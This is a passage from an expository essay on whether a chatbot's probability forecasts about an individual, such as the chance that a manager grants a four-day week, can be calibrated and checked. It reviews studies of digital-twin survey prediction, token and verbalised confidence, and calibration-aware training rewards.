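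The guarantee also requires a lot of data that neither forecaster has used before. For the forecasters to differ by more than ten points in at most a fifth of cases, the formula requires roughly 100,000 outcomes, ignoring constant factors. That number covers the worst case, and large errors can be detected with far fewer outcomes. The 18-point error among the 300 managers is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

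Even then, estimates may still disagree for some people, and the user's manager could be one of them. Roth and colleagues suggest devoting more time and expertise to these people, which is practical if there are few of them. A chatbot could tell the user that two reasonable methods give 50% and 73%. Researchers who compared two estimates of breast cancer risk similarly thought it might be best to show women both.

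### The same score for different people

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone who receives it. She imagines an algorithm that gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome.

| Emily considered as | Share with a score of 8 who have the outcome |
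|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race and age, but not by sex. Saying that Emily's 8 means 80% because the scores are calibrated by race assumes, without argument, that race is the right reference class for her. According to Hu, calibrating the scores within more groups doesn't remove the problem, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, we could define a group that contains only the people it got wrong.

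That last argument holds forecasters to too strict a standard. Nobody could have identified the people a forecaster got wrong before the outcomes were known, and Dawid's tests exclude such groups for that reason. But the example of Emily doesn't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have checked the scores by sex. Similarly, a developer who reports that "73%" is calibrated across all users hasn't shown whether it is calibrated for managers at companies like this user's.

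Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a way to answer Hu's paper, though he doesn't discuss it. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and turns the result into a number. Even the one-in-six probability for a die comes from ignoring everything about the throw except the die's symmetry. Describing the person more fully doesn't determine a single probability either, since two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of man.

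On this account, the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people should choose one that is calibrated on the cases they care about. If the method's probabilities for those cases add up to 73, then 73 of the events will happen, and someone who values each event equally can plan around that total.

This is a good reply to the demand for one true number, but someone still has to choose the set of cases. The chatbot's developer may care about all users' requests, while the user cares about companies like hers, so a method that suits the developer may fail her badly. They can at least argue about this choice openly, by saying what they want the forecasts for.

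She also has only one manager and one request. Höltgen thinks that good calibration in the past gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to trust a single new forecast. He calculates that if a method's forecasts are too high by 20 points on average across a large population, at most about 10% of possible samples of 200 cases would, by luck, show an average error below five points. For samples of 500, it is at most 0.4%. A good record helps her only if the tested cases resemble hers.

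### A record that would give "73%" content

So "73%" can be wrong as a forecast from a method with a track record, even though it doesn't measure anything inside the manager. That is enough for the first view, which needs a number that someone can score. The second view is right that the manager has no single correct probability, but neither do the intensive-care patients, and forecasts about them can still be better or worse.

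To build such a record, a developer would have to define what counts as agreeing, save each forecast before the manager answers, and collect the answers, including from users who never return to the chatbot. The forecasts should be calibrated overall and within groups that a user could name in advance, such as small companies or managers who have refused a similar request before. If another method, even a crude points score, often gives very different figures, the developer should check which is wrong and correct it.

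Even a ten-point margin of error requires about 80 cases, as calculated earlier. If a tenth of the model's forecasts are near 73% and a fifth of the managers work at small companies, the developer needs about 4,000 requests to get 80 forecasts near 73% for managers at small companies. Checking 20 groups would produce about one false alarm even if the model were perfectly calibrated, so the developer would need a second sample to confirm a single bad result.

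With this record, the developer could tell the user that roughly 73% of managers at companies like hers agree when the model's forecast is 73%. If her company has never let anyone work four days, she should ask whether the record includes such companies. If it doesn't, nobody has checked whether the 73% holds for managers in her manager's position.

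## How much models know about a person beyond the average

The closest thing to such a record comes from studies of "digital twins", which are language models used to answer survey questions as a particular person would. Researchers give the model data about one real person, ask it questions, and compare its answers with the person's own.

The best-known result is encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants then completed several surveys twice, two weeks apart, including the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work. A language model read each interview and predicted that person's answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean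 Surrogates*, cite the headline figure from the study's first version, in which the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later.

The 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a model would do with no interview. If the two-hour interview accounts for much of that figure, a good description of a manager might also greatly improve a model's predictions about him.

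### The score for knowing nobody

Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column of this table shows each score divided by the participants' own score of 79.5%.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Relative to the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
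| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for every participant requires no knowledge of any individual, but it is already 75% as accurate as using the participants' own earlier answers. If the first version of the study had a similar baseline, its score of 85% was only about two fifths of the way from that baseline to the accuracy of the participants' earlier answers.

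Still, with the interview, the newer model closed half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. With the survey answers added, it closed two thirds. So on these questions, a current model can capture a good deal about a person beyond the average. Other studies have found much less, for reasons that matter to anyone who asks a chatbot about her manager.

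### Average, stable deviation and noise

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average answer to the question, the person's stable deviation from that average, and noise. Suppose a survey asks managers to rate, from 0 to 100, how free employees should be to choose their own hours. The average rating is 60, and the user's manager answers 35. When asked again a month later, he answers 45.

The manager's deviations from the question's average of 60, −25 and −15, give some information about him, but they differ, so at least one of them contains noise, such as the effect of a bad morning. Suppose his stable deviation is −20. If he rates everything about 5 points lower than other people do, the remaining −15 is specific to this question.

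Two answers aren't enough to find one person's stable deviation, but researchers can estimate how much of the variation is stable across many people. Write the two deviations as d₁ = s + e₁ and d₂ = s + e₂, where s is the stable part and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise is equally large both times and unrelated to anything else, then

correlation between d₁ and d₂ = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of e)

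In the Twin-2K-500 dataset, about 2,000 Americans answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Their deviations from the average answer had a correlation of 0.612 between the two rounds, so 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable and the other 38.8% was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 percentage points specific to particular questions and 6.4 points from people's general tendency to answer high or low.

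To measure how much of this a model captures, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer from both the model's prediction and the person's answer, then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result, here called the deviation R², is 0% if the model's predictions are unrelated to how people differ from the average. Because of the noise, no model could score above 61.2% on these questions.

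The dataset's creators built a model with GPT-4.1-mini that reached 5.28% and recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own first-round answers recovered 58% of that part, so most of what the model missed was not random.

The results were similar in three other datasets. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is exact agreement. The four studies define accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

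| Questions | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Deviation R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies with Twin-2K-500 participants | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | Qwen2.5, trained on 170 other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

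In every row, giving everybody the average answer was more accurate than using the model. But the models' predictions did reflect a little of how people differ, whereas the average, like the rule that forecasts 60% for every manager, is the same for everyone. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions in the first row to other participants, the deviation R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.04%, so the original predictions contained some information about the individuals.

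The average answer is an unfair baseline in one respect, because calculating it requires other people's answers, which a chatbot asked about a four-day week doesn't have.

### How 500 answers added almost nothing

The new studies in the first row come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). A team of 23 researchers designed the 19 studies and invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to take part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The team gave each digital twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics.

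Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between prediction and answer, as a share of the scale. This measure is generous, since predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629 on average, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Adding 14 demographic facts raised the score to 0.746, and adding all the other information raised it to 0.748. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

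The extra answers did help the model rank people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated the twins' answers with the participants' answers. The correlation averaged 0.145 when the model had demographic facts and 0.197 when it had the full data.

A model's ranking of people can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, which is one point off each time. Given more data, it might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

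A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

### What a regression found in the same records

Five hundred answers about personality and reasoning may not reveal much about how a person will answer unrelated questions. Ahn and colleagues tested this by fitting a ridge regression, which shrinks its weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. It used the same records as the language models and made predictions for people left out of the fitting.

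| Questions | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| New studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

So the records contained at least two to three times as much information about people's deviations from the average as the language models extracted. But the regression had an advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Those answers could show, for example, that people with a certain pattern of earlier answers tended to give high ratings on that question. The language models had to infer the connection from general knowledge. Ahn and colleagues therefore present the regression as a reference point, not a fair competitor.

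Park and colleagues' data show roughly how much data this advantage requires. They trained decision trees, another standard statistical method, on participants' demographics and other survey answers, and varied how many people's answers to the target question the trees could learn from. With 25 people, the trees matched 57.6% of answers, worse than always giving the most common one. With 200 people, they matched 69.8%, about the same as the language model given an interview.

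For the user's question, nobody is likely to have a record of 200 comparable managers' decisions with a description of each manager. Without that data, nobody can fit a formula, and a language model may be the best forecaster available.

### A forecast about ten points from the base rate

These results give a rough idea of how far a chatbot's percentage should stray from the base rate. As an illustration, suppose that half of all managers agree to some request, and that a model can predict their decisions as well as GPT-4.1 predicted answers in the new studies. The deviation R² is then 4.44%. By the relation between R² and the spread of calibrated forecasts, the standard deviation of the model's forecasts should be

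√(0.0444 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √0.0111 = 0.105

or about 10 points. Most of its forecasts would lie between 40% and 60%.

A forecast of 90% should be rare. It lies 0.4 from the base rate of 50%, so its squared distance is 0.4² = 0.16, while the average squared distance (the variance) is only 0.0111. Even if every other forecast were exactly 50%, at most 0.0111/0.16, or 7%, of the forecasts could be as extreme as 90% or 10%. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a thousand would be that extreme.

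This is only an illustration, because most of the survey answers were ratings, not yes-or-no decisions, and nobody knows whether managers are equally predictable. It can also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because a correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too extreme. The calculation assumes that someone has already corrected those errors.

The same calculation gives very different spreads for other kinds of information:

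| Information | Prediction | R² | Typical distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview | Choices in games for real money | 0.01 | 5 or 6 points |
| 500 earlier survey answers | Answers in new studies | 0.04 | 10 points |
| Two-hour interview | General Social Survey answers | 0.21 | 23 points |
| Interview and other survey answers | General Social Survey answers | 0.28 | 26 points |
| The person's own earlier answer | The same question four weeks later | 0.37 | 31 points |

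The two figures for the General Social Survey come from probabilities that Claude Opus 5.5 stated for 200 of Park and colleagues' participants. Each measures how much lower the model's Brier score was than that of a forecaster who gave everyone the sample's overall distribution of answers. The other figures are squared correlations, so the comparison is rough. With demographic facts alone, the model's improvement was only 0.03, similar to the figures for most outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge.

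A chatbot also has to get the base rate right. In the new studies, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as much as the 10-point adjustment that its information about the person could justify. So if a chatbot tells a user "60% of managers would agree, but yours sounds flexible, so 70%", the 60% may be as doubtful as the extra ten points.

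### Information that bears on the question

Park and colleagues' model did much better than the ones that Ahn and colleagues examined. It was newer, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the new studies, and both had a lower deviation R² than the older GPT-4.1.

A more likely reason is that the interviews and surveys covered the same topics as the questions. The interview asked about participants' families, work and political views, as does the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated those in the interview, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

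Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within Twin-2K-500. The model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific deviation on ten questions about support for certain policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions, even though people's answers to those were almost as stable. They point out that the records may have lacked the relevant facts or the model may have failed to use them.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tried to separate these explanations. They had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each on topics such as their values, fears and relationships. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 predicted their choices from the interview transcripts.

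| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The other participants' most common answer | 0.407 |
| Full interview | 0.400 |
| Ten main questions only | 0.395 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Summary of the interview | 0.388 |

GPT-5 did no better with the full interview than with no information. The study is small, but its margins of error rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

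Su and colleagues then had a second model, from a different company, examine 453 wrong predictions by GPT-5. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. It attributed most of the others to GPT-5 overlooking a relevant passage or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A third model agreed with 91% of these classifications, though no human checked them.

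The second model also read every transcript without seeing the participant's choices. It found something relevant to the dilemma in about half of the cases, but found an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782. When it found relevant material, the option that material supported was the person's real choice 35% of the time. The most common answer was right in 48% of the same cases.

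So evidence that sounds relevant can be worse than none. If a chatbot explains its 73% forecast by citing a detail from the description, such as that the manager "dislikes surprises", the explanation may sound relevant but is weak evidence that the forecast is any good.

The interviews did reveal something about personality. When GPT-5 also saw the follow-up questions and answers, it identified a participant's self-reported type on the Myers-Briggs, a popular personality test, within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33%. But its predictions of participants' choices hardly improved. Participants had described what they were like, but their descriptions didn't show what they would do when two of their values conflicted.

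The user describes her manager in a few sentences. The closest match in Park and colleagues' study is a paragraph that participants wrote about their own background and personality. With that paragraph, the model matched 59.7% of their answers, hardly more than the 59.3% matched by always guessing the most common answer.

When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so length alone isn't the explanation. The remaining text still contained concrete answers on many topics.

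### Models trained to predict people

The results so far mostly concern general-purpose chatbots. Developers can also train a model specifically to predict individuals, and the strongest evidence for this comes from Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues released in November 2026 and described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on more than a million answers and choices by individual people. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicts the rest. For example, it might use someone's views on work and family to predict how justifiable they think it is to cheat on taxes.

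Chiron correctly predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers across 29 areas of behaviour, for people whose records it had not seen in training. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 39.3% and 41.8% with the same information. Chiron came first in 28 of the 29 areas.

This is a large improvement, and it shows that the general-purpose models failed to predict a lot of behaviour that was predictable. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowledge about individuals. Training on thousands of people's answers to a questionnaire also teaches a model the usual answer to each question, and the main comparison is with other models, not with always predicting the most common answer.

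Chiron's lead over other models was much smaller on unfamiliar questionnaires. In the 25 areas included in its prediction training, it led the best of the other models by about 10 percentage points (52.2% against 42.5%). In the four areas that Ye and colleagues kept out of that training, it led by about 2 points (39.1% against 37.0%). Most of the advantage seems to depend on training on other people's answers to the same kind of question.

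A model's knowledge of people needn't be limited to averages. Park and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on other participants' answers to the target questions. Given only demographic facts about each new person, the trained model matched 62.2% of answers, slightly more than always guessing the most common answer would. Given interviews and surveys, it matched 75.2%, up from 69.0% before training. So the training had taught it to make better use of the information it had about each person.

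Such training can also make a model worse at predicting answers to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained on Twin-2K-500 participants' answers, and both recovered less of the question-specific deviation than they had before that training. In the social science experiments, one trained model had a deviation R² of 7.57% on the studies it was trained on and 0.73% on new studies. A model trained on thousands of real requests to managers might therefore do well on the user's question, but one trained on personality questionnaires might not.

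*Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her question. Its Large Behavioral Model, from the AI lab of the company OMGene, predicts what people do in situations involving conflict, trust or pressure. Some situations are hypothetical, and others are ones participants remembered from their own lives, such as a time when colleagues pressed them to break a rule. The model receives a person's psychological test scores and chooses among possible actions, usually five.

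With five personality scores, the model was right 48% of the time, about the same as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its accuracy rose to 56% with ten scores and 62% with 20, after which further scores made little difference. Claude's accuracy stayed between 46% and 47% however many scores it had. The model also improved on a measure that penalises always choosing the popular options, from 0.26 to 0.45 with 20 scores, so it wasn't just getting better at guessing what most people do.

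This is the best evidence here that detailed information about someone's character can improve predictions of what they do, but the result is hard to apply to a stranger. Yellin and colleagues held back a quarter of the situations for testing, but they don't report holding back any participants. A list of 20 scores may be enough to identify a participant, so the model could have drawn on that person's choices in other situations.

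The prompts may also have given some answers away. In one published example, the model has to predict what a man did when his manager wanted him to break a rule. The prompt includes his statement that it was "very clear" to him that his action violated ethical standards. All the models saw the same text, so this doesn't explain why the Large Behavioral Model did better. But a user asking what someone will do next week has no such hints to give the model.

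### From survey answers to reactions

In most of these studies, models predict what people say about themselves on a questionnaire. The user wants to know how her manager will react when she asks him for something that may require his money or effort.

Park and colleagues' participants also played five games with real money at stake, then played them again two weeks later. In the trust game, for example, a player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The amount triples, and the stranger decides how much to return.

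Two-hour interviews about participants' lives did little to help models predict their choices in the games. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.11 with the interview and 0.04 with demographic facts. The participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44, so their behavior was at least partly stable.

The same predictions look much better when the correlation is calculated across the five games for each person instead of across people for each game. The correlation is then 0.48 with the interview and 0.56 with only demographic facts. This score mostly reflects knowledge of which games lead nearly everyone to hand over more money.

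The model was also wrong about the average. Participants sent 68% of their money in the trust game, while the model given the interviews predicted 51%. They put 74% into a shared pot in another game, where the model predicted 54%. A model with no information about anyone predicted close to 50% in both games. If a chatbot's estimate of what managers usually do is off by this much, its percentage for this manager will be badly wrong even if it correctly estimates how this manager differs from others.

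Other errors may lean in the opposite direction. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to give more socially desirable answers than people did, and that the twins' answers correlated less with people's on questions where social desirability mattered. When Su and colleagues' model misread evidence in the transcript, it typically predicted that people would follow rules, avoid conflict and honour every obligation, although they had made more pragmatic choices. A chatbot with the same tendency might predict that a manager will be more accommodating than he is.

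Some reactions could be easier to predict than survey answers. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews were more informative about facts and behaviour than about political and social attitudes. The user can also add decisive facts, such as a company policy against part-time work.

But the people in these studies supplied their own interviews, test scores or writing, whereas the chatbot has only her description of the manager. Even a complete account of his views might not be enough to predict his answer, which will also depend on who is asking, when, and what else he has to deal with that week.

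A person's own earlier answer to the same question was the most informative thing in any of this research. For a manager asked for a four-day week, the closest equivalent is his reply to the last employee who asked for one. That is a looser match than a repeated survey question, because the other employee may have had a different job or asked at a worse time.

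## Whether models' stated probabilities match what happens

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of a model's probabilities about particular people. It used records from RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site where registered users can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave a language model between 3 and 72 of one user's earlier reactions to comments, again as the only evidence, followed by a new comment. The model had to answer 1 for "like" or 0 for "dislike". The researchers rescaled the token probabilities of the two answers to add up to one and compared them with the user's actual reaction.

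The study tested two small open models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 13,759 reactions by 783 users. It also tested a copy of each model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on 57,185 reactions by other users. For comparison, it included a rule that uses each user's past share of likes as the forecast.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
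| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.55 |
| 3B model | 49.1% | 0.165 | 0.281 | 0.61 |
| 8B model | 53.6% | 0.200 | 0.294 | 0.59 |
| 3B model, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 0.188 | 0.76 |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.83 |

Without fine-tuning, both models did worse than looking up how often the user had liked comments before. They even did worse than ignoring the user. About 61% of all reactions were likes, so writing "61%" every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. (The past share did slightly worse than that too, probably because some users had only three earlier reactions. Someone who had liked all three got a forecast of 100%.)

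The untuned models had a higher AUROC than the simple rule, so their predictions did contain some information about who would like what. The 3B model was still right less than half the time, probably because it predicted too many dislikes.

Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's R² substantially, to about 0.32, which is higher than the winning entries achieved for any outcome in the Fragile Families Challenge. People's reactions can evidently be fairly predictable when a model has their earlier reactions to similar things and has been trained on thousands of other people's reactions.

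### Equal confidence in right and wrong predictions

The untuned 8B model gave its predictions an average probability of 74.9% when they were right and 72.0% when they were wrong. The average over all predictions was 73.6%, but 53.6% of them were right. This 20-point difference accounts for the whole calibration error.

The test's format helps to explain this. The user's earlier reactions appeared in the chat as the model's own replies, so the probability of "1" was a guess about how a string of ones and zeros would continue. The model's original training had presumably never scored such guesses against real readers' reactions, so nothing ensured that reactions it rated 74% likely would occur 74% of the time.

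Fine-tuning supplies that link. For each training case, the model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real reaction. If a share *q* of similar comments get a like and the model gives them all a probability *p*, its average loss is

−q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 60% of the comments get a like, for example, the average loss is 0.72 when the model gives 74% and 0.67 when it gives 60%. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the probability towards the observed frequency.

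After fine-tuning, the 8B model's average confidence was 78.3% when it was right and 66.2% when it was wrong. The second figure may look too high, but even perfectly calibrated forecasters are fairly confident about many of their mistakes. One who says "75%" every time, and is right 75% of the time, has the same confidence in both cases. If confidence is calibrated and a share *a* of the predictions are right, then

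average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong = variance of confidence / (a × (1 − a))

The fine-tuned model's 12-point gap corresponds to confidence that typically varied by about 15 points from case to case. A small gap is a sign of poor discrimination. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing average confidence with accuracy.

Longer histories made both the untuned and the fine-tuned 8B model more accurate, but the untuned model became less confident and the fine-tuned one more confident. A user who adds detail about her manager therefore can't assume that a higher percentage means the detail made the forecast more accurate.

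These models were small and read comments, mostly in Luxembourgish, without the articles the comments were about. A commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 68.7% of the time without fine-tuning, but Google's interface doesn't provide its token probabilities, so nobody could check its calibration. The study also didn't directly test the percentages that a chatbot writes in its answers.

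### The percentages that models write

Chatbots tend to state their confidence using a few high, round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports tests in which 89% to 97% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were multiples of five, although only 21 of the 101 whole numbers on that scale are. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the share was still at least 70%.

Models are often highly confident in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence in answers they had researched. GPT-5.6-sol put almost all of its answers between 90% and 100%. Fable 5 used more of the scale, but it was right on only 30 (65%) of the 46 answers it rated between 80% and 89%, where its confidence averaged about 86%. The number of confident mistakes depended on how strictly the researchers graded the answers, but many remained under every method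 they tried.

Some newer models err in the other direction. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models questions about changes in land use over four decades of satellite images. Some answers could be computed from records, and others required a map.

| Model | Mean confidence, records | Accuracy, records | Mean confidence, maps | Accuracy, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94% | 63% | 79% |
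| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 95% | 84% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 79% | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 84% | 77% | 82% | 64% |

Both Claude models were underconfident by at least 15 points on each kind of question, while Qwen was overconfident by 8 points on one and 18 on the other. Because these results involve satellite images rather than managers, they don't show how the user should adjust a 73% forecast about her manager. They do show that subtracting ten points from every chatbot's percentage would make some chatbots worse calibrated.

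The form of the answer also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue box. A sensible reply is that it might be. They counted how often the model expressed certainty when the puzzle left the answer open.

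| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | 80% |

The result for scores may be somewhat inflated, because a 5 could express certainty that nobody could tell where the pencil was. It also comes from one small model that answered without reasoning first. Still, a model can evidently give the top score to a puzzle that it correctly answers with "might", and a user who asked only for the number would not see that uncertainty.

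### What a confidence rating measures

A model's stated confidence should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that it mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

Models first answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they saw their answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the ratings predicted each model's choice and how well they predicted whether the answer was correct.

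In four models that answered without a reasoning step, numerical ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The ratings predicted the later choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically 0.20 higher. For token probabilities, the difference was only about 0.02. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B rated more than 98% of its answers at 100 on a set of exam questions where all four models got less than half right.

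A threshold could partly explain why ratings predict a model's choices better than they predict correctness. If a model sends every answer it has rated above some level, the ratings will predict its choices very well even if they contain only evidence about correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from the ratings everything they shared with the token probabilities. What was left still predicted the model's choices but was almost useless for predicting correctness, so a threshold can't fully explain the result. In four reasoning models, ratings also predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness.

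If ratings work the same way in forecasts, "73%" partly measures how likely the model is to keep its answer, "he'll agree". That likelihood might depend on how coherent the user's description is, which has little to do with how often such managers agree.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause in the internal activity of three families of small open models. In one family, a weighted sum of this activity had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. Another weighted sum predicted the model's stated confidence. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The models contained useful information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence hardly reflected.

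In another comparison, the model's internal patterns for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (0.26) when it only had to rate its confidence, but pointed in opposite directions (−0.63) when it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. Most people asking about a manager would also combine the two steps, having the chatbot think the case through and finish with a percentage. Nobody has shown that large current models have the same problem, but asking for the percentage separately takes little effort.

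In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small set of components that raised stated confidence in two 3B models. They located these using cases where replacing a confident wrong answer with the correct one, and changing nothing else, made the model much less confident. Suppressing the components in a Llama model cut its calibration error on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A different adjustment left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146. Suppressing the components may simply have lowered most ratings towards the model's average accuracy.

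Numerical scores seem especially hard to correct. When Mazzaccara and colleagues amplified 20 internal features linked to uncertainty, 32 of 34 sentences that had wrongly expressed certainty now expressed appropriate doubt. The same treatment changed only one of 241 scores that had wrongly expressed certainty.

### How training contributes

Language models first learn to continue text that people have written. A model learns from this text how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do" (*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, 2026). People writing online say they are "95% sure" far more often than "41% sure", and usually nobody checks whether they were right.

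Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Miao and Ungar cite earlier work in which this training raised stated confidence further. In their own tests, the original versions of a Qwen and a Llama model never averaged above 67% confidence on any question set, while the instruction-tuned versions averaged about 88%. Some of that increase could be justified if the tuned models were also more accurate.

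*Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024) found the same effect of tuning on token probabilities for real people. André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave 17 models descriptions of people from US census data and asked, for instance, whether each person earned more than $50,000. The models' probabilities were informative but badly calibrated, too close to 50% in untuned models and too extreme in instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models were better calibrated when asked to write a percentage than when their token probabilities were used. Two years later, the test on likes and dislikes covered things people did rather than facts such as income.

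Grading adds to the problem. According to a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues, cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*, marking answers simply as right or wrong rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a guess stated with 95% confidence earns as much as the same guess stated with 30%.

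### Rewards based on scoring rules

The obvious repair is to score the confidence too. Wang and colleagues describe a method that adds the Brier score to the reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times and states a confidence *c* each time.
2. A program checks each answer and sets *z* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each response gets a reward of z − (c − z)².
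4. The training makes responses with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 95%, it scores 0.9975 when it is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.43. If it states 70%, it scores 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. As with any Brier score, the average is highest when the stated probability equals the actual chance of being right.

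The method only partly works. Wang and colleagues found that before this training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the reward above, its calibration error fell, but it didn't get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its success rate was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only about 10% lower.

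Training can reinforce only the numbers a model produces. If it writes "70%" once in a thousand responses and training samples eight responses per question, "70%" has less than a 1% chance of appearing among them. Most of the time, the model learns only which of the few numbers it often writes is least inaccurate.

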